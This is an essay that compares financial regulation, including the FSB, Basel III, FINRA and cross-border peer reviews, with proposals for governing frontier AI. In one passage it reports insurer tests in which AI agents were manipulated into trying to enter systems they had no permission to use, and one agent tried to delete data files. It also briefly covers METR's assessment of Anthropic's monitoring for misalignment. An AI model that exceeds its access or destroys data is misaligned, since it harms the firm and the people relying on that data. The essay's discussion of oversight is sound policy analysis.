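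An AI standard could combine measures in the same way. A compute threshold would cover a very large model even if its developer claimed it was harmless, and capability tests would identify a small model that was unexpectedly good at hacking. Developers would find it harder to game both measures than either one.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects AI thresholds because they are imperfect, but the errors might be larger for AI than for banks. A bank that understates its risk weights still knows what loans it has made, and an auditor can check the contracts, whereas a developer acting in good faith may not know what its model can do until users find out.

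### The FSB's softer guidance on AI

Standard-setters who cannot agree on a number can publish advice on good practice instead. The FSB did this for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. Its 10 June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls its 12 practices a "menu" and says they are not intended to set an international standard. The FSB said in its announcement that it had not developed the practices for the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help firms respond to those risks.

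The first four practices concern the whole firm. Its directors should set a strategy for AI, make clear who is accountable, include AI in the firm's existing risk management and revise these arrangements as the technology changes. The other eight cover individual uses of AI:

- assessing how important and how risky each use is;
- choosing a suitable model;
- keeping data accurate and secure;
- understanding how the system reaches its results;
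- testing and monitoring its performance;
- keeping people in charge, more closely where the risk is greater;
- defending against cyberattacks;
- managing dependence on outside suppliers.

The draft includes examples from real firms, and *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, by Freas, Werry and Simon, summarises several of them for clients of the law firm Skadden. One bank built an AI model for trading but postponed it after testing showed that it did not consistently beat the older non-AI model. Another used generative AI to draft credit reports in 15 minutes instead of more than a day, but the tool extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy, so people still had to check its output.

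The FSB published the final text on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final text has more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, and that the practices are still voluntary. The paper also describes tests at a large life insurer, where people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

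The process took about four months from draft to final text, while Basel III took a year and then several more years to apply in full. It was quick partly because the FSB asked for little. The GFMA (2026), a banking and markets lobby, broadly agreed with the draft and asked the FSB not to let the practices or case studies become detailed rules.

The practices may still have some effect, since Freas and colleagues expect them to influence supervisors. A bank examiner who has read them can ask a bank why it keeps no list of its AI systems, and the bank will want a good answer. Voluntary practices for AI developers would have less effect, because most countries have no equivalent examiners for those companies.

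Banks also complained of "information gaps", meaning that suppliers told them little about a model's training data or what happened to the banks' own data. A bank that follows the guidance can ask for better terms, but the developer may refuse.

### Who writes AI standards now?

AI has no Basel Committee, but several organisations do part of the job.

| Organisation | Who does the drafting | What it has produced | Who has to follow it |
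|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Government scientists from ten members, including the US, the UK, Canada and the EU | Joint tests and advice on how to run them | Nobody |
| ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations | Experts chosen by national standards bodies, many of them from companies | Standards on vocabulary, risk management and how an organisation should manage AI | Companies that want a certificate, or whose customers or governments ask for one |
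| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, with comments from companies and campaigners | Commitments on transparency, copyright and safety | Developers that sign, as a way of showing that they obey the AI Act |

The institutes are the closest equivalent to the Basel Committee. They are public bodies that have tested frontier models, and their network already compares methods across borders. But China does not belong to the network, and the American member has been unstable. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months as head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kahn reports that some believe the centre had lost influence in power struggles within the Trump administration.

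ISO and IEC have the broadest membership, including both the United States and China, and companies know how to work with them. Their main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and keep improving. A developer could follow it carefully and still release a dangerous model, because it does not limit a model's capabilities. ISO standards also commonly take about three years to write.

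The European code is the most specific about frontier models. Under its safety chapter, a developer explains in advance how it will judge when a risk is unacceptable and sends the authorities a report on each model, much like a safety case. The AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The code could serve as a first draft of an international standard, though other governments may not want to adopt a text they had little say in writing.

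A technology stability board could divide the work among these organisations, as the FSB does in finance. The institutes might write the tests and ISO the rules for running a safety department, while the board checked that the tests and rules were compatible. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the joint statement that Canada signed in September called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, which governments cannot require until someone has written the tests.

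### A self-regulator on the model of FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants the industry to pay for an organisation that would do this. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the American brokerage firms it polices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the plan Hassabis published on 14 July. Developers would give a new body their frontier models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. This would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The rules would cover foreign models and those with public weights. Most board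 members would be independent, and the rest would represent industry, government and the open-source community. The benchmarks that define a frontier model would change with the technology.

PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that Hassabis hoped the American system could become the basis for international standards. Kahn compares this with medicines, where regulators in many countries rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. He also points out that a government that built a model for its own military would not need to sell it in the United States, and so would have no reason to submit it for testing.

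Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, as did Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would have the SEC supervise the new body.

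By September the political support had weakened. President Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised him against a standards body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies went ahead without that support, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

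Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not explained how the body would enforce these standards.

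Without the government's involvement, the plan would lose much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels is largely out of business. Without a similar requirement, a developer could leave the Standards Authority for Frontier AI if it disliked a ruling.

FINRA has critics even though it has legal backing. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it over small investors. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases. SLCG thought that at least 13 brokerages qualified as high-risk in the first year FINRA could apply that label, but FINRA applied it to none.

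### Gomez's objection, and the case for industry expertise

Amodei had asked for temporary waivers of antitrust law so that competing developers could discuss safety. Aidan Gomez of Cohere replied that these laws "were set up to prevent the formation of cartels", and called the request "a huge red flag" about the motives behind it, as Platt and Dobby report. He did not want to play down the technology's dangers, but he objected to who would write the rules and wanted an independent third party.

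A safety standard can protect large companies without anyone intending it. If a full set of tests costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing a model, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. Company representatives on the board might also learn what their competitors were about to release. Hassabis wants the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow. When competitors agree to hold back their products, customers usually pay more and wait longer, even if the competitors have a good reason.

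Cohere is a smaller competitor of the three companies, so Gomez has an interest in this too. But the remedy he proposed would limit Cohere's influence as well as theirs.

The argument for involving the industry is that few people outside it know how to test a frontier model properly. Nguyen and colleagues consider people with this skill the scarcest resource and write that private companies increasingly employ them. Outside testers also need access to the models, and developers now grant it one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A standard written without the developers might require a test that nobody can run or that measures the wrong thing.

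The Basel Committee faces a milder version of this problem. Banks understand their own risks better than officials do, so the Committee asks them for data and comments, but officials decide the rules. When the Committee let banks use their own risk models to help calculate their capital requirements, it later had to limit how low those requirements could go.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by who pays for it. People funded from outside the industry would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools and lend engineers to build them. Public-interest institutions would run the tests. Multi-year funding agreements with the companies would also guarantee access to their models, including those they use only internally. Allied governments would have reserved seats, because officials in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo are unlikely to accept an American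 industry body as the judge of an international standard.

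## How do governments review each other's financial oversight, and could they do so for AI?

A country can copy an international standard into its law and still supervise its banks badly, so FSB members have agreed to let officials from other countries examine their financial oversight. A similar review for AI would examine how governments oversee developers, not the developers themselves.

### An FSB review from start to finish

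The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (FSB, 2017) describes two types of review, both run by the FSB's Standing Committee on Standards Implementation. A country review covers one or two topics in a single member, while a thematic review covers one topic, such as bankers' pay, across all members. The committee aims for one or two thematic reviews a year and about three country reviews, enough to reach every member in eight years.

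In a country review, the secretariat suggests topics after consulting the country and the IMF, and the committee chooses. The country has two months to answer a questionnaire and supply the relevant laws and guidance. A team of three to five officials, mostly from other members' authorities, studies the answers. Each works the equivalent of five or six full-time weeks over six to nine months, at their employer's expense.

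The team briefly visits the country to question its authorities, and can meet banks if the country agrees. The secretariat then leads the drafting of a roughly 15-page report, which makes recommendations but gives no grades. The country can correct factual errors and add its own response.

The committee debates the draft with officials from the country under review present, and the Plenary approves it. The Plenary decides by consensus, which under the handbook does not mean unanimity, so one country cannot block a review that a clear majority supports. The country under review may ask the Plenary to remove highly market-sensitive information before publication, but it can't have a passage removed for being politically awkward.

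One or two years later, the country sends the committee a short note on its progress. If the country has fallen behind, the Plenary can send it a letter from the chair, discuss the delay with it or publish its concerns, but it cannot fine anyone.

### Other ways to check a country

The IMF and the World Bank run the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which their staff and experts examine a country's whole financial system. They test how banks would cope with a severe recession and may rate the country's supervision against international standards. FSB members have agreed to an assessment every five years. An FSB peer review typically follows two or three years later and often covers what the country has done about the most important advice. The review is less comprehensive than the assessment, according to the FSB's *Peer Reviews* page.

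The Basel Committee compares the text of national bank rules with its own standards and gives one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". These reviews cover 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The Committee recently graded the United Kingdom's rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

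The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts more pressure on countries. Its reviewers check a country's laws and their results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. Countries that have serious weaknesses but agree to fix them go on a public "grey list". A "black list" names the most dangerous cases, including North Korea and Iran.

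Foreign banks tend to check customers from a grey-listed country more carefully, or avoid them. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. South Africa joined the list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete, and left in October 2025 after completing them.

### Credit Suisse and the review of Switzerland

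Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had suffered years of scandals and losses, including a loss of about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021. Clients withdrew large sums in October 2022, and again, much faster, in March 2023. The bank arranged to borrow up to 50 billion francs from the Swiss National Bank, but this did not restore confidence. On 19 March the government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse.

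Before the merger, Switzerland had volunteered for an FSB review and the FSB had set its scope. The review covered the rules for banks that are too big to fail, so the collapse was a real test of them. Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led a team with officials from Australia, Italy, Britain, the United States and the EU.

The FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024) notes that Credit Suisse's capital and liquidity ratios had always exceeded the requirements, some of which were stricter than the international minimum. The Basel Committee had also given Switzerland the top grade for matching the international rule that banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. But depositors withdrew their money faster than the rule's designers had assumed.

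Much of the report therefore concerns supervision. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had about 550 full-time staff, but only 18.5 full-time positions for directly supervising the two largest banks, or 63 including specialists and enforcement staff. FINMA also relied heavily on outside auditors, who might hesitate to report a major weakness because the banks paid them directly. It could not easily act against individual managers, had few penalties it could impose and lacked a clear framework for intervening early.

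The FSB made ten recommendations. The table shows the main ones and what has happened since.

| Recommendation in February 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| More resources for FINMA | The IMF still found resource constraints in 2025 |
| Rules that make senior managers personally accountable | In a draft law of August 2026, for banks with at least 250 employees |
| Powers to intervene early | In the same draft |
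| Power to publish enforcement proceedings | In the same draft, which would generally require FINMA to tell the public about completed cases |
| Stronger requirements for banks' recovery plans | In the same draft, for systemically important banks |
| A new approach to outside audits, perhaps with FINMA hiring and paying the auditors | The IMF asked in 2025 for FINMA to have the power to commission and direct this work |
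| A permanent public guarantee for emergency loans to a failing bank | The government had sent parliament a bill in September 2023, before the review came out |

The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), which announced the August draft, also proposes giving FINMA the power to fine banks. The government took comments until 19 November, so these changes were still proposals two and a half years after the review. The Swiss Bankers Association warns in its *Press releases* that FINMA could become a "super-authority", and objects to using one bank's crisis to justify stricter rules for other banks.

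A separate bill on capital has moved faster. The government wanted UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with core capital, so that losses abroad would not weaken the Swiss parent. The upper house of parliament chose 90% instead (Siegert, 2026, *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS*), and a lower-house committee supported the same figure on 24 November (*Lex UBS*, 2026). The FSB had called for stronger capital requirements at the merged bank, but its ten recommendations did not include this measure.

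### Do governments act on reviews?

Switzerland had received some of this advice long before the crisis. In its first review of the country, in 2012, the FSB encouraged FINMA to hire more people, carry out more inspections itself and improve its oversight of auditors. It also said the power to impose fines would be desirable. In 2023, the biggest bank failure in Swiss history exposed some of the same weaknesses.

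The public guarantee is a similar case. In 2016 the FSB published principles on temporary funding for large banks in trouble. The Swiss government announced plans to guarantee such funding in March 2022, but had to create the guarantee by emergency order a year later because ordinary law did not provide for one (Swiss Federal Department of Finance, 2024).

The second review probably deserves little credit for the reforms now under way. In its announcement, the government attributes them to the Credit Suisse crisis and a parliamentary investigation. The IMF made overlapping recommendations in 2025, many of which were already in the government's plans, according to FINMA's *FSAP report 2025 by the International Monetary Fund*. The FSB's review may have strengthened the case for reform, but a collapse that threatened the whole economy would probably have led to reform anyway.

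The Basel Committee has better evidence that its reviews change national rules. By the time it had assessed all its members once, it had found more than 1,000 deviations from its standards, and countries had corrected most of them during the assessments, according to the trade publication Investment Executive. Philstar's *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015) reports that both places amended their capital and liquidity rules during their assessments. A country that does this can improve its grade before the grade is published.

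The number probably includes many small drafting errors, and some governments have refused to change rules that matter to them. In 2014 the Basel Committee called the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, partly because they exempted some derivatives from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. The Committee has since renamed the grade "partially non-compliant" for greater clarity, according to its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022) page. *Basel Committee at 50*, from the Indian think tank NCAER, says that resistance grew as the 2008 crisis faded and that some countries found the assessments too mechanical.

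How quickly a country fixes a problem also depends on who has to make the change. A bank supervisor can often correct its own regulation in a few weeks, but the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, could not give itself the power to fine banks. That requires a law, and parliament may not prioritize it until a bank fails.

### What an AI review would ask

An AI review could begin with four questions about the government's powers:

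- Can it test a frontier model before release? Reviewers would ask how many days the testers get, whether they can try the model without its safeguards, and whether the power covers models that a developer uses only internally.
- Can it demand information? They would ask what a developer must hand over, how quickly, and what happens if it refuses or leaves something out.
- Does it receive incident reports? They would check the deadlines, whether near misses count, whether testers must report as well as developers, and who passes warnings to other countries.
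- Can it stop a deployment? They would ask who can give the order, what evidence that person needs, and how hospitals and other users would cope.

The Swiss case shows why reviewers should look at practice as well as law. For the first question, a team could ask for records showing when testers got access to each of the last three major models, what they found, when the developer released the model and whether it fixed anything first. A legal right to test would be of little use if testers always got access just two days before release.

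For the fourth question, reviewers could watch a drill. The FSB asked Switzerland to hold crisis exercises with several authorities and to consider cross-border drills. An AI exercise might begin on a Friday evening with a report that people were using a model to attack water companies. The reviewers would time how long officials took to reach the developer, agree on an order and warn the countries where people used the model. A drill before June might have shown that the American order against Fable 5 would cut off every user, not only foreigners.

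South Korea and China both have laws that reviewers could examine. The answers below come from China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, its 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

| Question | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release? | No general government test. Developers of the largest models must assess the risks themselves and send the results to the science ministry | Public services that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms |
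| Demand information? | Yes, the ministry can demand documents and inspect a company if it suspects a violation | Yes, including explanations of training data and algorithms |
| Receive incident reports? | Partly. Developers of the largest models must monitor and respond to safety incidents, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting each one | Partly. Network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a model could behave dangerously without causing one |
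| Stop a deployment? | Yes, the ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | Yes, authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules |

On paper, China has the stronger powers over AI models before release. But its 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a dangerous internal model could fall outside them. Reviewers would also want to know how much of the security assessment covers hacking or biology rather than political content.

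Reviewers of South Korea's AI oversight would probably start with the penalties. A company that ignores an order to stop faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. The reviewers might recommend a higher fine and a deadline for incident reports. Both changes would need new rules or legislation.

### Thin laws and scarce reviewers

For many countries, the answer to all four questions would be no. The law alone would also mislead reviewers in some places. In Britain, it would lead them to underrate the UK AI Security Institute, though if they looked only at the institute's test results, they could miss that a developer may refuse to take part. In the EU, the European Commission has the main powers over general-purpose models, so a review of Germany would largely assess the Commission's work. The FSB handles this overlap by reviewing both the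 EU as a single jurisdiction and the member states that belong to the FSB.

An AI body could start with a thematic review, which the FSB's handbook allows even where no international standard exists. The review can recommend writing a standard. Every member would answer the same four questions, and the body would publish the answers side by side. Countries with no developer of their own could still learn what to ask for, and might find that none of them had a way to receive a warning from abroad.

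Finding reviewers would be harder than paying for them. Using the FSB's figures, three country reviews a year, each with five people working for six weeks, would take 90 person-weeks, less than two full-time jobs. But the people who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one mostly work for developers or the few safety institutes. An institute that lends its best tester for six weeks may have to postpone its own work.

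The FSB generally avoids using outside consultants in country reviews. A similar body for AI might have to use them, with a rule that nobody reviews a government that oversees their employer. It could also combine technical experts with people such as former bank supervisors, who may know little about language models but can recognise when an authority has stopped asking difficult questions.

A grey list of countries with weak AI oversight would probably do less than the financial one. Grey-listing works because countries need foreign banks, and those banks have their own reasons to be careful about dealing with listed countries. If reviewers listed a country with a leading AI developer, foreign customers might keep buying its models because they had no good alternative. The list would hurt a small country seeking AI investment much more than it would hurt the countries whose oversight matters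 most.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

Reviewers would also need secret information. A report on how well a government tests for biological weapons could help someone build one, and a developer would not want a competitor's government to learn its training methods. The FSB partly solves this problem for banks. National authorities collect confidential data from firms, reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing it, and in some countries the firms must also consent.

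For AI, reviewers could often check the process without seeing the most dangerous details. They might confirm that testers had tried to get a model to help with a virus, that a qualified biologist had judged the answers, and that the government had acted on the result. They would not need to read the answers. But some governments would refuse to let officials from a rival country see even this much, so the published report should list what the reviewers could not examine.

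METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 shows how much confidential evidence can matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

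The reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process has no such check. The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire that asks companies how they follow it, including how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Their answers make companies' policies easier to compare, but a company with weak monitoring could describe it truthfully in general terms and still look careful.

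An FSB review also begins with a questionnaire that the country under review fills in about itself, but reviewers then ask for documents, visit the country and question its answers in front of officials who do the same job in other countries.

METR and the OECD both collect evidence about companies. In a peer review of the United States, where Anthropic is based, reviewers would use METR's findings to examine the government's oversight. They would check whether any public authority had seen the examples that Anthropic withheld, whether that authority's staff could judge them, and whether it could have made the company improve its monitoring.

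## How well has the financial model worked?

Large banks are much safer than they were in 2008, though it is harder to tell how much the FSB contributed. Its members have been slower to deal with risks outside the banks.

### Safer banks

The Basel Committee regularly collects figures from more than 100 banks. Among the large international ones, average core capital rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in mid-2011 to about 13% by the early 2020s, using the Basel III definition for both dates. The rise since 2009 was probably bigger, because many banks had already raised money by 2011 and older rules let them count weaker forms of capital.

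In 2021 the FSB published an evaluation of its reforms for banks that are "too big to fail", meaning those that governments feel they have to rescue. Investors who expect a rescue lend to such a bank at lower interest rates than its risks justify, so the FSB compared systemically important banks with other banks, before and after the reforms. Suppose a very large bank could borrow at 3% when a smaller one with similar finances paid 3.5%, and the gap later narrowed to 0.2 percentage points. That would suggest that investors had become less sure of a rescue.

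The evaluators found that this advantage had shrunk since the crisis but had not disappeared. The banks had much more capital, and there was little sign that the reforms had reduced lending overall. But authorities still faced obstacles to closing a large bank without public money. After the draft came out in 2020, Randal Quarles, then the FSB's chair, warned that the benefits "cannot be realized unless they are operationalized", as American Banker's *Fed's Quarles urges nations to strengthen bank resolution plans* reports.

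The pandemic had already tested the financial system in March 2020, when companies drew heavily on their credit lines and investors sold even US government bonds to get cash. Large banks kept lending, and none failed. In remarks the Financial Stability Board published in March 2026, Bailey called the financial sector's resilience to recent shocks "a testament to the reforms".

But banks had a lot of help. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month, while governments paid wages and guaranteed business loans, which kept many borrowers from defaulting. The episode showed that banks could supply cash in a panic, but not that they could absorb the losses of a deep recession without support.

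The protection worked in an emergency that its designers had not foreseen, which is encouraging for a board modeled on the FSB. An AI board could similarly ask for backups and incident plans without knowing which failure would come first.

### How much credit does the FSB deserve?

The 2021 evaluation measured the effects of the reforms, which national governments put into law. To measure the FSB's own effect, researchers would need to compare its members with similar countries that went through the crisis but did not join. There are no such countries, because the major economies all joined at about the same time.

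Many of these countries had their own reasons to act. The United States published the results of its first tough stress test of large banks in May 2009, weeks after the G20 created the FSB. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial reforms, in 2010 after enormous losses at home. The FSB may have made national reforms more alike, or helped regulators resist lobbying by their own banks, but figures on bank capital do not show these effects separately from those of other causes.

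Scholars also disagree about who deserves the credit. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that international economic institutions did well after 2008. Trade and output at first fell as fast as they had after 1929 but recovered much sooner, and governments mostly avoided a return to protectionism. Officials also negotiated Basel III in about two years, compared with about five for Basel II, which supports his view of international cooperation.

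Eric Helleiner, another political scientist, was more sceptical in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014). He argued that the Federal Reserve did more to contain the crisis than the G20, especially by lending dollars to foreign central banks, which then lent them to commercial banks in their own countries. These loans peaked in December 2008, four months before the FSB was founded. American officials presented the FSB as a fourth pillar of the world economic order, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, but Helleiner thought it had too little power to count as one.

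The two books conflict less than their titles suggest, because Drezner judged the whole system, including the Federal Reserve, while Helleiner asked how much difference the new institutions had made. If Helleiner is right, an AI board would matter less in an emergency than the national agency that can give orders to the developer involved.

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), the law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued that regulators answer to politicians and companies at home. They can agree on a rule that benefits everyone, but they have trouble when it imposes costs on some members' firms, because a network of regulators can neither compensate the losers nor punish a member that breaks its promise. The FSB later began peer reviews, which were meant to help hold members to their promises.

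### Waiting for one another on Basel III

The last part of Basel III fits Verdier's argument well. The Basel Committee agreed on it in 2017, and members were supposed to apply it by January 2023. Its limits on banks' own risk models cost some banks much more than others.

The dates below come from the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), which Quarles led, and from two later updates, JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026* and Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026).

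| Jurisdiction | Most of the 2017 package | Rules on trading losses ("market risk") |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since 1 January 2025 | Postponed twice, to 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Due at the start of 2027 | Rules finished but delayed |
| United States | No date by October 2025; the Federal Reserve called a meeting on new capital proposals in March 2026 | Rules unfinished in October 2025 |

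The American draft of July 2023 would have raised capital requirements for large banks by an estimated 16%. Banks campaigned against it, including on television, and regulators never put it into force. The European Commission then delayed its market-risk rules to stay aligned with other major jurisdictions and preserve a "global level playing field", according to JD Supra.

Concern about competition can therefore slow everyone down. Schindler argued for common rules on the grounds that risk moves to wherever rules are weakest, but the same fear gives a country that is ready to act a reason to wait for one that isn't. Other countries are behind too, besides the United States and Britain. Australia and Argentina had taken no steps on market risk by October 2025, and India and Mexico had gaps elsewhere in the package.

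Quarles calculated that nearly 20 years would pass between the start of work on Basel III and its full adoption. He wrote that some FSB members thought the delay itself had become a risk to the financial system. A standard for frontier AI that took even a quarter as long would apply to models very different from those its drafters had tested.

### The bank failures of spring 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5% a year and the market rate rises to 4%, a buyer will pay about $80 for each $100 of face value. The bank could ignore such losses as long as it did not have to sell the bonds.

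On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to hurry. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank in New York failed on 12 March, Credit Suisse collapsed later that month, and First Republic failed on 1 May.

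American regulators guaranteed every deposit at the first two banks because they feared the panic would spread. Karen Petrou, who runs the Washington consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, cites this as evidence that neither Basel's standards nor Dodd-Frank ended taxpayer bailouts. She is right about the guarantee, although regulators later recovered the cost from other banks through a special charge.

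Silicon Valley Bank failed partly because of how the United States had applied the Basel rules. Basel's standards are for internationally active banks, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve exempted banks of Silicon Valley Bank's type from the 30-day liquidity rule. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of the old requirement in December 2022. Basel III would also have counted some bond losses that American rules left out. But most of the losses were on bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity, and Basel III leaves out those losses too.

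Quarles was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2019. The same review concluded that changes to regulation and supervision in those years had made the bank's problems harder to deal with. Quarles disputes this conclusion.

In his G20 report, he credited the parts of Basel III already in force with protecting the world's banks from a worse crisis in 2023. That is plausible, because the largest American banks, which had to follow the full liquidity rule, attracted deposits from smaller ones. An AI board would still have to watch developers just below its thresholds, because a company too small for the strictest rules can cause trouble well beyond its own customers.

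### Risks outside the banks

Insurers, pension funds, investment funds and other non-bank firms held 49.1% of the world's financial assets in 2023. Their share has grown partly because tougher capital rules made some kinds of lending less attractive to banks. Many non-banks provide useful competition for banks, and insurers are subject to strict rules of their own. But a fund that borrows heavily, or that promises investors their money back at any time, can cause a panic much like a bank run.

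The FSB has had the most trouble getting basic information from its members. In 2015 it published recommendations on securities financing, in which firms borrow cash against bonds or lend the bonds. Members were supposed to send detailed data so that officials could see where debts were building up across borders. Ten years later, only one jurisdiction fully complied, 14 complied in part and nine did not comply at all, according to the FSB. The obstacles included unsuitable computer systems and confidentiality laws.

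Money market funds also disappointed, even though governments largely did what the standard-setters asked. These funds invest in short-term debt, and many investors use them like bank accounts. Standards agreed in 2012 were meant to make runs less likely. A 2020 review found that countries with about 95% of the industry's assets were generally following them, but investors had still rushed to withdraw from some funds that March.

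Some of the rules may have encouraged investors to withdraw their money. If a fund could block withdrawals once its cash fell below a certain level, investors had a reason to leave before that happened. The FSB proposed further reforms in 2021, but only seven jurisdictions had introduced or adjusted their tools by early 2024. An AI board should therefore check whether its rules work, since a country could fully adopt a testing standard and still miss the most dangerous behaviour.

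The FSB did better with privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In 2009 G20 leaders wanted firms to report these trades and to send standard ones through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and pay one if the other fails. Most of these changes are now in place, and the remaining gaps are in small markets. Authorities have been slower to use the data they collect.

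Crypto-assets are the closest parallel to what an AI board would face, since the FSB had to respond to a new technology that crossed borders. It completed its recommendations in July 2023. Payment Expert's *FSB warns ‘global’ crypto oversight is still local* (2025) reports that two years later, 11 of 28 jurisdictions had final rules on financial stability risks, eight were consulting or finishing theirs, and the rest had partial rules or were at an early stage. Cooperation across borders still relied on agreements designed for older markets. Adoption was fast by the standards of Basel III, but a crypto company could still choose among very different sets of rules.

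### What the Quarles review found

South Africa asked for the review during its 2025 G20 presidency because of concern that governments were losing interest in the reforms. Quarles promised a "balanced and independent review" when the Financial Stability Board (FSB) appointed him that June. But he had led the FSB until 2021, and his four colleagues on the review all sat in its Plenary. One of them, Ryozo Himino, also chaired the committee that monitored implementation.

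Their interim report of 13 October 2025, which relied on monitoring that the FSB and other bodies had already published, found that the reforms agreed soon after 2008 had the highest rates of adoption and that later ones had often stalled. Quarles suggested that governments had acted on the early reforms because the crisis was recent, and that the pandemic had since distracted them. If so, the FSB deserves only part of the credit for the adoption of those early reforms.

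The review also found large gaps in the monitoring. In 2011 the FSB set out 12 requirements, the Key Attributes, for dealing with a failing financial firm. It regularly tracked only some of them, mostly through members' self-reports. For example, IMF assessments had found since 2018 that several members lacked a good way to fund a failing bank while authorities reorganised it. The FSB had never comprehensively checked whether members had fixed this. Quarles wrote that Switzerland had made commendable reforms after Credit Suisse, but that countries should not need a major crisis to act.

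Progress since then has been modest. In December 2025 the FSB described work on resolution as "evident but uneven", according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*. The Financial Stability Board's *Reports to the G20* notes that a 2026 peer review finally examined public funding for failing banks and found that members had more to do. The Quarles review's second report, in October 2026, dealt with how the FSB could design policies that members are more likely to carry out.

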